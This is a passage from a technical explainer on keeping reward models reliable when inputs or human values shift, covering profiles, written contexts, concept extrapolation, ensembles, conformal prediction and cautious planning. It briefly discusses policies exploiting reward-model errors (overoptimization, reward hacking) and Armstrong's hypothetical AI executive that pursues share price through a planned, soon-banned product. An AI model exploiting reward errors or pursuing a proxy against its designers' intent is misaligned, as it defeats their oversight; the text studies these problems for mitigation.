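| Simulated, GPT-2 | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food, GPT-2, 4 examples | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Food, GPT-2, 8 examples | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Food, GPT-2, 16 examples | 63.1% | 70.5% |

With choices alone, doubling the food-choice examples from 8 to 16 added almost nothing, which is the warning sign to look for. In the simulation, response times lowered the accuracy of linear attention on familiar types of people from 93.6% to 87.8%. The food test was also easier than learning someone's values from scratch, because participants had rated every food beforehand and the model received features built from those ratings. It only had to infer how each person combined them. The paper acknowledges that response times may be hard to collect reliably. For example, a chatbot user might hesitate because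 the two answers are close or because one of them is long.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used choices alone but drew on a language model's general knowledge of people. GPT-4 Turbo read between 2 and 32 choices by a simulated user and wrote a short profile of that user. A reward model then received the profile along with each new prompt and response. Its average agreement with five such users rose from 52.8% without a profile to 63.7% with a profile based on 2 choices, 69.6% with 8 and 76.2% with 32. With the users' true profiles, agreement was 80.3%.

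The reward model initially agreed with two of the five simulated users only 31% and 37% of the time, because their tastes were far from its defaults. Profiles based on 32 choices raised both figures to about 76%. But GPT-4 Turbo simulated the users by following written profiles, so their preferences were sure to fit in a paragraph. Real people's preferences may be harder to summarize.

### Describing the context in writing

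A designer who already knows what has changed can describe the change to the reward model directly. The model then has to adjust its scores to fit the description, but ordinary preference data do little to train this, because in many comparisons the same response is better in every context.

Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets. Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts, and the preferred response depends on the context. In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, which suits a student in a nutrition class, and the other covers the economics, which suits a student preparing for a business competition. A model that doesn't use the context can't exceed 50% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and people agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a check of 100 examples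 from each version.

The context comes in three forms. A criterion specifies what the response should contain, a scenario describes the situation that led to the prompt, and a profile describes the user in general. The table shows accuracy with each form.

| Model | Criterion | Scenario | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| Same model, fine-tuned to use context | 98.5% | 96.2% | 80.3% |
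| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% |

Every model did worse as the context became less explicit about what the person wanted. "Leave the floor alone" is a criterion, while "someone is asleep" is closer to a scenario, because the model has to infer what the person wants from it. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on Multifaceted Bench, a dataset from another research group, from 67.9% to 78.7%.

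Some models' scores barely change with the context. Pitis and colleagues tested models with a context saying that the goal was to find bad examples, so poor responses should get higher ratings. Llama 3 8B Instruct still favored the ordinarily preferred response in 86.5% of comparisons on one dataset, close to its 88.3% with no context. The fine-tuned model did so in 29.3%. A designer can run the same check without collecting labels by writing a context that should reverse the scores and seeing whether it does.

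If the scores are still wrong, the model may have received the wrong context or may have misjudged the right one. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two options and let a hat mark the model's estimate. If the true context is c and the model receives ĉ, then

$$\big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big| \;\le\; \big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c\big| + \big|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|$$

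The first term on the right is the error that would remain with the correct context, and the second is the effect of supplying the wrong one. Suppose the robot's model scores vacuuming a heavily dirty floor at −0.1 when someone is asleep, close to the true −0.2, and at 1.0 when everyone is awake. If the sensor misses the sleeper, the two terms are 0.1 and 1.1. The designer can enter the true context by hand, and if the errors disappear, the sensor is at fault.

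In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 more recent reward model configurations on a harder version of the task. Their benchmark has 1,097 cases, each with four responses that differ in style, such as formality, length or technical detail. Each response has its own prompt, written to make that response the best choice, and two paraphrases of that prompt. The best model picked the right response from a pair 70.0% of the time. The highest accuracy when choosing among all four was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

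Paraphrasing the prompt often changed the ranking. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate model on pairs, ranked the four responses the same way under all three wordings only 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model asked to rank all four at once, did so 16% of the time, although it was about as accurate. Designers who rely on a written context should therefore test several wordings.

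Zhou and Li did not test the fine-tuned model from Pitis's group, so their results don't show how much training on reversals would help. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, which vary only in style and are all in English. The largest models tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, are also weaker than the best models available in late 2026.

Companies already use written policies in place of some labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a developer's policy as input and classify content under it. The developer can change the policy by editing its text, whereas a traditional classifier has to learn the policy from thousands of labeled examples and be retrained when it changes. OpenAI recommends this approach when risks are changing quickly or a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier.

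OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still be more accurate than a model that follows a written policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that applied several policies to each text and counted a model as correct only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 52.2% for a similar tool that OpenAI uses internally. Developers can read the model's reasoning to see how it interpreted the policy, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning may include invented content.

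Policies help most when they state what people want. A description such as "someone is asleep" only names a circumstance. If the old labels never covered that circumstance, adding the description to the input turns the concept shift into missing overlap, and the score is still an extrapolation. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that two models that agree on every observed attribute are guaranteed to agree on unobserved ones only under assumptions about how the unobserved attributes relate to the observed ones. Even accurate descriptions can mislead a model that has not learned how to use them. When Zeng's group gave the fine-tuned models Wikipedia's account of each state's economy, performance improved on health insurance but fell on predicting who had moved.

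### Choosing among candidate rewards

The repair that takes the least work from the designer is answering a few questions chosen by the system. Many reward functions fit the old labels, and training normally returns only one of them. A system could instead keep several and ask the designer about cases that these functions score differently.

Stuart Armstrong calls the underlying problem model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, illustrates it with the definition of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Modern surgery made it possible to stop a heart without the other two following. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to the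 new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

Let q translate each situation from the new, more detailed description of the world into the old one. A new reward R* is a candidate if R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every situation e of the kind the old reward R covered. The reward has splintered if reasonable candidates assign different rewards to other situations. This can happen even if the designer's values have not changed, as with the robot arm that had to choose between size and color.

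On labeled weekdays, the vacuuming robot always worked in daylight with everyone awake. Three candidates for heavily dirty floors fit those labels:

| Situation | Always vacuum | Vacuum only in daylight | Vacuum only if nobody is asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, someone asleep | Vacuum | Leave | Leave |
| Dark afternoon, everyone awake | Vacuum | Leave | Vacuum |
| Daytime nap | Vacuum | Vacuum | Leave |

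Asking about night can rule out the first candidate but can't tell the other two apart. Asking about the dark afternoon and the nap shows which of the three is right, if the owner answers accurately.

Fewer noisy labels are also needed when there are only a few candidates. Suppose one candidate values vacuuming a heavily dirty floor at night at 1.0, the other values it at −0.2, and labels have a noise standard deviation of 0.5. If one of the candidates is right, choosing the one closer to a single label is wrong 12% of the time, and choosing the one closer to the average of four labels is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the true value is 0.4, the procedure will still pick one of the two wrong candidates. The designer should therefore check the chosen candidate against labels that were not used to choose it.

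*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) automates both steps. It trains a network with several output layers, called heads. Each head has to fit the old labels, while an extra loss term pushes the heads to make different predictions on unlabeled inputs from the new condition. The method then requests labels for the inputs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) found that a related method worked on image datasets in which a misleading feature matched the label in every training example. Earlier methods of adapting to new data all failed on these datasets. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) calls such a perfect match between feature and label a complete spurious correlation.

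Armstrong's group worked on a similar case, which he describes in an AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In the training images, smiling people have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people have the word "sad", so a classifier could learn either the expression or the word. The group built a benchmark that requires a system to produce both candidates once it encounters unlabeled images where the two conflict. Armstrong found that these unlabeled images determine which candidates are worth considering, because they show which features do not always occur together.

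The group also considered CoinRun, a simple video game in which agents learn to run to the right because the coin is always on the right during training. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an algorithm called ACE generalized to one test environment. It calls this "a good start" and suggests that ACE could scale to a full solution, but success in one environment is little evidence for that. All of these experiments have a known right answer. They test whether a system can find the feature that people already care about, which is easier than finding out how people's values depend on a new circumstance.

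Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raises a more basic objection. The Bitcoin blockchain reaches a new length nearly every day, so for any reward, there is another candidate that fits all the old labels but reverses once the blockchain reaches some future length. Armstrong agrees that the number of candidates is huge and growing, but expects few of them to be reasonable. Human values rarely reverse for no reason, and people asked about such a reversal would reject it.

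That answer is convincing for the blockchain, but it relies on knowledge about people that the old labels don't contain. It also helps less in realistic cases, because values do reverse when someone falls asleep, and a system that treats every reversal as absurd would exclude the right candidate.

Filan also points out that combining the candidates can fail, since averaging a reward with its exact opposite gives 0 everywhere and leaves the system with no preference between outcomes. Armstrong accepts that cautious combinations don't work for directly opposed values and describes them as a placeholder for a better method. He also sees asking people as a stopgap for current systems. He thinks the harder problem is getting the right candidate onto the list, and that most of the problem is solved once a system is uncertain whether to aim for videos of happy people or actual happy people.

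### When the designer has no settled view

Sometimes the designer can't choose because they have never thought about the question. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive trained to increase a company's share price. It has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. As the AI planned from the start, the government bans further production and the company closes, but the shareholders own rare, devoted companions that raise their social status.

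The plan raises two questions. The first is whether the teddies are worth more to the shareholders than the drop in share price. This question is unexpected, but people could answer it by estimating both amounts. The second is whether making such creatures is acceptable. Armstrong writes that he could answer yes or no, depending on facts such as whether they suffer. He adds that the answer may also depend on which analogy comes to mind first. Someone who thinks of pets may be more likely to approve than someone who thinks of servants.

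People sometimes form a preference while answering, as some of the raters in PRISM did. A designer can test for this by showing the same case to randomly chosen groups, each after a different analogy. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the designer can use more labels of the same kind to estimate the effect of the presentation more precisely, but not to learn which presentation is right.

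Armstrong argues that people usually handle new moral questions without disaster, and that AI systems need to learn the same skill. He concedes that people sometimes reach actively evil conclusions, so copying how they extrapolate would also copy some of those failures. Franklin and colleagues note that parliaments spend much of their time clarifying old concepts for new situations. When a legislature redefines death, it makes a decision that it can explain and later revise. A designer without a settled view is in a similar position, and should record the answer as a decision, with its reasons, so that nobody later mistakes it for a measurement of what people wanted.

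## Deciding how far to trust and act on the reward

An agent often has to act before its designer has repaired the reward or even identified the shift, so the designer has to decide how much to rely on the scores. The usual evidence is the reward model's error on held-out labels, the disagreement among several reward models, or a range of plausible values around each score. Designers normally compute all of these from the old labels, so these measures can indicate high confidence in a score even when the value it is meant to estimate has changed.

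Suppose the owner's ratings of each kind of floor have a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The average rating then has a standard error of 0.018 for lightly dirty floors, which have 800 weekday labels, and 0.035 for heavily dirty floors, which have 200. Despite these small standard errors, both scores are 1.2 too high at night. The score for lightly dirty floors looks more certain, even though those are the floors the owner most wants left alone at night.

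### What agreement between reward models shows

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same purpose with some random variation, such as different random seeds. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, using the variance of the members' scores.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds. A larger reward model, standing in for people, supplied the labels and later scored the results. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. They then picked the highest-scoring of 12,500 responses to each prompt. Choosing from so many makes it more likely that the selected response was scored too high by mistake. Compared with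 a single reward model, the ensembles raised the larger model's final score by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. With wrong labels, the plain average still led to overoptimization, but the lowest score and the variance-adjusted average did not.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious combinations of reward models also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The judge's preferences never changed, so these results concern covariate shift.

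In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with nearly identical held-out accuracy can behave differently on other data. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The largest summarization models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out labels, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

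Summaries chosen by an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining beat the original language model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

Other errors survived because every member of the ensemble made them. Lists made up about 8% of the labeled responses in the helpfulness data, but about half of the language model's responses after it was trained on the ensemble's score. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimization can push responses far from the labeled data, where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The members then disagree little even though the score is wrong.

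Suppose each training run produces a reward model at random, and let r̄ be the average over all possible runs. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that a policy trained on the mean score of n such models approaches the performance of a policy trained on r̄, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With a large enough ensemble, the policy therefore performs about as well as one trained on the true reward if r̄ equals the true reward. For the robot, r̄ is the weekday value, so the average of a thousand reward models would be just as wrong at night as the average of five.

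Making ensemble members more varied helps only to a limited extent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that models from different companies do not necessarily fail independently, and that disagreement alone is not enough to rank errors that all judges endorse. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that upper bounds on error calculated from agreement do not hold when models share consistent errors.

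Disagreement within an ensemble may be especially uninformative when its members share most of one network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) fits ten reward outputs onto one network, which takes about 9 gigabytes of storage instead of 90. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three outputs on a shared network led to about the same true reward as three full reward models, so sharing need not hurt performance, but it can hide uncertainty. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which studies models that predict a robot's movements, replaced five outputs on a shared network with five separately trained models, and the ratio of actual error to disagreement improved by a factor of two. Even then, according to the paper, disagreement measures at most the uncertainty about a model's parameters, not whether the model leaves out something important.

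Scores from reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so each member of an ensemble can add its own constant to its scores for every response to a prompt. The ensemble's lowest score and variance then depend partly on these arbitrary constants. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each labeled pair centered near zero.

### What a prediction set guarantees

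For numerical ratings, a prediction set is an interval around the score. Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets with a guaranteed success rate, whatever the reward model. In its simplest form, the designer:

1. sets aside n labels that the reward model was not trained on and computes the size of the model's error on each,
2. sorts the errors and, for a 90% guarantee, takes the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up,
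3. adds and subtracts that error from the score of each new input.

With 99 labels, this is the 90th smallest error. If the next label comes from the same condition, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, so the label falls inside the interval at least 90% of the time.

Covariate shift breaks this reasoning because some errors become more common than others. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore it with importance weights. For a new input x, the old errors and the unknown new one receive the shares

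$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

The designer adds up the old errors' shares, from the smallest error to the largest, until the total reaches 90%. The designer assigns the new input's share to an infinitely large error, because nobody knows its label. If that share exceeds 10%, the old errors' shares can't reach 90%, so the interval is infinitely wide.

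Suppose 25 weekday labels are set aside, 20 for lightly dirty floors and 5 for heavily dirty ones, and their weights add up to 25. After the party, a new heavily dirty floor adds a weight of 4, so its share of the total is 4/29, or 14%, and its interval is infinite. With 50 labels in the same proportions, its share is 4/54, or 7%, and the interval is finite.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, aiming for intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary intervals did so 90.2% of the time without a shift, but only 82.2% of the time after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Correct weights raised this to 90.8%, and weights estimated with a classifier raised it to 91.0%.

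One of their classifiers, a random forest, sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input coming from the new condition, which implies an infinite weight. They capped its probabilities at 0.99, which did no harm in their test, where the conditions overlapped by design. But where overlap is missing, the same cap could turn an infinite interval into a finite one with no guarantee.

The guarantee also requires p(r | x) to stay fixed. The weights adjust the old inputs to match their frequency in the new condition, but the errors on those inputs are still calculated from the old labels. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) states that the shift must be pure covariate shift and the weights must be known or well approximated.

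With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the robot's 90% interval for the owner's rating of a heavily dirty floor runs from about 0.18 to 1.82. At night, the owner's ratings average −0.2, and only about 23% of them fall inside that interval. The share is the same for lightly dirty floors, so reweighting the two kinds of floor cannot raise it.

If the designer uses audit labels in the first step instead, the interval is valid again. Nine labels are enough for a finite 90% interval. With many audit labels, the interval for a heavily dirty floor would run from about −0.8 to 2.8. This range includes both good and bad outcomes, so the designer should not act on the old score.

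*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, from July 2026, shows how doing without new labels can make prediction sets less useful. It requires the 90% guarantee to hold separately for each true label, for example among unacceptable responses as well as acceptable ones. As in the two-worlds argument, a method without new labels has to return the same sets in two conditions that differ only in their labels, so to meet the guarantee in both, it must include labels that are unnecessary in one of them. In the extreme, it lists every label for every input, which meets the guarantee but gives no information about which label is correct.

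The paper also calculates how many audit labels are enough. With two possible labels, a 90% guarantee and 95% confidence, its procedure needs at least 42 examples of each label before it can exclude anything. If only 10% of responses are unacceptable, finding 42 of them requires labeling about 420 randomly chosen responses. Locating the best cutoffs to within ε takes on the order of log(K)/ε² examples per label, where K is the number of possible labels. These figures are for guarantees that hold for each label separately, and an average guarantee needs fewer examples.

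One of the paper's experiments tested a human action recognition system on a dataset recorded with different sensors. Prediction sets built from the old labels were meant to contain the right action 90% of the time, but did so only 50.1% of the time, and almost never for the action they covered worst.

### How much the old evidence is worth

If an audit suggests that only the mix of inputs has changed, and the old labels cover the new mix, those labels are still useful after reweighting. The chatbot company's held-out error was 10% on the old mix of questions but 18% when weighted for the new one. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble shows where more labels would help, but it misses errors the models share. Weighted prediction sets keep their coverage guarantee on average over the new mix, but they can fail more often for a rare kind of input.

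Without overlap, no weighting of the held-out labels can provide information about inputs the held-out data doesn't cover. Suppose half the floors have broken glass on them, the held-out data includes none of these, and the robot makes the wrong decision on 4% of the others. Its overall error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 52%. Disagreement about the glass would be a good reason to stop, but its absence wouldn't justify continuing. The correct prediction set for the glass-covered floors is infinitely wide.

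After a concept shift, low held-out error, ensemble agreement and a narrow prediction set are not evidence about the new values. Low error means the model has learned the old values well, agreement means several models have learned the same old values, and a narrow set describes how people used to label the input. If the designer can record the context that changed, such as someone being asleep, the problem becomes one of missing overlap. The ensemble may then disagree, and a correctly weighted prediction set becomes infinitely wide.

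The designer often doesn't know which shift is present. Good results on old labels are then weak evidence that the reward model can be trusted, because they would be the same whether or not values had changed. Bad results are still informative, since a reward model that fails in the labeled condition is unlikely to do well in a new one.

| Finding | Held-out error on old labels | Disagreement within an ensemble | Prediction sets from old labels | Sensible use of the reward |
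|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with overlap | Accurate after reweighting, if the effective sample size is large | Shows where labels are scarce, misses shared errors | Valid on average after reweighting | Act on it, and check rare inputs separately |
| Covariate shift without overlap | Covers only inputs that resemble the old ones | High disagreement is a warning, low disagreement proves little | No guarantee for uncovered inputs | Act on covered inputs, and label or avoid the rest |
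| Concept shift | Measures the fit to the old values | Can be near zero where values have changed | Can be narrow and wrong | Don't act on it until repaired, unless a limit on the change settles the choice |
| Not known | A high error is a warning, a low one proves little | Same | Same | Collect audit labels, and until then choose actions that are easy to undo |

New methods for measuring uncertainty need the same scrutiny. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares its method with more than a dozen others by measuring each one's accuracy on the half of the test examples where it is least uncertain. This test can reveal overconfidence about changed values only if the test labels come from the new condition.

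### Ranking two policies when the reward may be wrong

A designer does not always need accurate scores. To choose between two policies, it is enough to know that the better-looking one would still be better after the largest plausible error. Suppose each step's score could be wrong by at most d, in either direction. Over H steps, the estimated total for one policy is then off by at most Hd. In the worst case, the reward model overrates one policy by Hd and underrates the other by the same amount. With J for a policy's true total and Ĵ for its estimate,

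$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi_1)-\hat J(\pi_2) - 2Hd$$

The first policy is certain to be better only if its estimated lead exceeds 2Hd, which is 1.0 for H = 10 and d = 0.05.

This is often too strict, because two policies usually have many steps in common, and any error on those steps affects both totals equally. Let μ₁(s, a) and μ₂(s, a) be the expected number of times each policy takes action a in state s. The required lead is then only

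$$d\sum_{s,a}\big|\mu_1(s,a)-\mu_2(s,a)\big|$$

If two cleaning plans cover ten floors and differ on two, each plan has two steps that the other lacks, so the sum is 4 and the required lead falls from 1.0 to 0.2. If the policies share no steps, the sum is 2H, which gives the first bound again. The designer can estimate the visit counts from simulation or unlabeled experience because they don't involve the reward.

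Knowing the direction of the error can also lower the required lead. Suppose one plan vacuums ten heavily dirty floors at night, and another vacuums five of them and leaves five alone. The weekday scores put the first plan ahead by 5 × 1.0 = 5.0. If the owner's values could have changed by 1.2 in either direction for any action, the required lead would be 1.2 × 10 = 12. But the designer may know that leaving a floor alone is still worth 0 and that noise can only lower the value of vacuuming. The largest possible error, and so the required lead, is then 5 × 1.2 = 6.0. The lead of 5.0 is still too small, and the first plan is in fact worse by 1.0.

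The calculation is only as reliable as d, which has to include any change in values. The designer can set d from prior knowledge, such as the owner's assurance that noise changes the value of a floor by at most 0.2, but audit labels are more reliable. If the standard deviation of the label noise is 0.5, about 385 labels for one kind of floor would estimate its average value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. An audit of several kinds needs more labels for each, because all the estimates have to be right at once.

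Prediction sets calibrated on audit labels can also provide d, but a 90% interval misses up to 10% of the time at each step, so the chance of at least one miss over ten steps could be close to 100%. Using 99% intervals limits that chance to 10%, provided the policy meets the same mix of inputs as the audit. These intervals require at least 99 audit labels. Ensemble disagreement alone is not a valid source of d when values may have changed.

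If the estimated lead is too small, the formula also shows where to collect more labels. Labels are most useful in states where the two policies' visit counts differ most and the possible error is largest.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The ranking bound compares existing policies, but an agent can also account for uncertainty about the reward while it plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this with inverse reward design, which treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. In their example of the engineer who did not think of lava, the robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass.

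The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the environment they had in mind. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each type of terrain. Let w be a candidate for the true weights and φ̃ the average features of the behavior that the written reward produces in training. The probability of the candidate is then

$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}$$

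Here P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, and β is the designer's assumed skill. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so rating every behavior highly doesn't make a candidate more probable. No behavior in training involves lava, so changing the weight on lava changes neither part of the fraction. After the update, the robot has learned that grass is bad but is as uncertain about lava as before.

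Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose the value of a lava cell could be −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, and a detour costs 0.5. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes the expected reward drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of candidate weights and choose the path whose worst result is best:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_i\; w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

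The worst case for the lava path is −10, so the robot takes the detour. The planner can pick one worst candidate for the whole path or a separate one for each step. The second option is more cautious and worked better in preliminary tests. It works as long as, for each type of terrain, some sampled candidate rates it badly, whereas the first option needs a single candidate that rates them all badly.

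Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. An action worth 0 under every candidate will beat any action worth less than 0 under at least one candidate. When in doubt, the robot therefore stands still if standing still is worth 0, or tries to repeat its behavior from training if that is worth 0. Using the training behavior as the reference point did best in the preliminary tests, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones. With that reference point, the vacuuming robot would vacuum when in doubt, which is wrong at night.

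In the main experiment, lava covered 5% of the new maps. Robots that followed the written reward literally drove into lava more often than robots that used inverse reward design, which reliably avoided it when each terrain type had its own feature. In a harder version, the robot had 50 raw measurements of each cell and no lava feature. Inverse reward design still worked well when the designer fitted the reward directly to those measurements, but it did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into grass, dirt or target. The behavior used to infer the reward then depended on the classifier's categories, which are not a linear function of the measurements, so both the reward and the uncertainty about it were harder to infer.

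In all of these tests, lava looked different from the familiar terrain, so the method addresses missing overlap. It can also help with changed values if the features include the context. For example, if "someone is asleep" was always false in training, the weight on that feature stays uncertain and the robot holds back. But if the robot sees only the floor, the weekday behavior gives it good evidence that dirty floors are worth vacuuming, so it vacuums at night.

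### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid unfamiliar good things too, such as a giant pot of gold. The vacuuming robot has the same problem if it can't tell whether it is facing the morning after a party or the night. Vacuuming is worth 0.84 per floor on average in the first case and −0.36 in the second. If the probability of night is q, vacuuming has a positive expected value when

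$$0.84(1-q) - 0.36q > 0$$

which means q is below 70%. A worst-case planner leaves the floor alone even if q is 1%, and so gives up 0.84 per floor 99% of the time. Asking the owner once would avoid both mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect follow-up questions to be essential. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later version of the method, describes a milder aim than the strict worst case: choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible candidates.

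A larger KL penalty is another form of caution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the harm from an error in the reward can grow exponentially as the penalty λ gets smaller. Suppose the robot initially vacuums half of the heavily dirty floors. Training on the weekday score of 1.0 raises this share to 73% with λ = 1 and to 98% with λ = 0.25. Under the night value of −0.2, the robot should vacuum only 31% of them with λ = 0.25. A larger penalty reduces the damage at night but also the benefit after the party.

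Caution in one stage of training may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models trained first on a fixed dataset and then on new responses. Stronger pressure to stay close to a reference model in the first stage led to more exploitation of reward errors in the second. The designer therefore has to recheck the reward whenever training resumes.

### Lower bounds on the reward

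Semi-pessimistic reinforcement learning is less cautious than worst-case planning. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for agents that have a few labeled experiences and many unlabeled ones. They replace each missing reward with a low but plausible estimate and then apply a standard learning algorithm. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Fit a flexible model, such as a random forest, to the labeled rewards.
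2. Use the labeled data to fit a simple linear model to the errors of the flexible one.
3. Use the unlabeled data to fit another linear model to the flexible model's predictions.
4. Add the two linear models together and subtract a multiple of the standard error.

The unlabeled data make the third step very precise, so the final estimate can be more precise than one from the labels alone. The theory requires the labeled data to cover the states and actions that the best policy would choose. The labeled and unlabeled data together must cover everything any policy could do.

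The method is intended for deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which implanted electrodes send pulses to the brain. A device records the patient's brain signals every second but measures slowness of movement, which determines the reward, only every two minutes. Zhu and colleagues built a simulation from one patient's data, with 160 labeled and 19,200 unlabeled observations, and averaged the results over 200 runs. Rewards are negative, so totals closer to zero are better.

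| Treatment of the missing rewards | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from labeled and unlabeled data (semi-pessimistic) | −1,124 |
| Lower bound from labeled data, plus caution about future rewards | −1,142 |
| Ordinary prediction, no caution | −1,166 |
| Unlabeled data ignored, with caution | −1,179 |
| Unlabeled data ignored, no caution | −1,198 |
| Lowest reward in the labeled data | −1,205 |

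Moderate caution gave the best result. The most cautious option, filling in missing rewards with the lowest observed reward, did worse than discarding the unlabeled data.

The method assumes that the labeled and unlabeled data come from the same decision process with the same reward function, so it doesn't account for concept shift. If a patient began to care more about a side effect than about slowness, the bound would still describe the old priorities. For the robot's heavily dirty floors, the lower end of a 95% interval around the weekday average is 1.0 − 1.96 × 0.035 = 0.93, but the true value at night is −0.2.

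To protect against changed values as well, the designer has to subtract a separate allowance. If noise could lower the value by up to 1.2, the cautious score for a heavily dirty floor is 0.93 − 1.2 = −0.27, and the robot doesn't vacuum. If the owner can rule out a drop of more than 0.2, the score is 0.73 and the robot vacuums. The weekday labels determine the 0.93, but the allowance has to come from the owner or from new labels.
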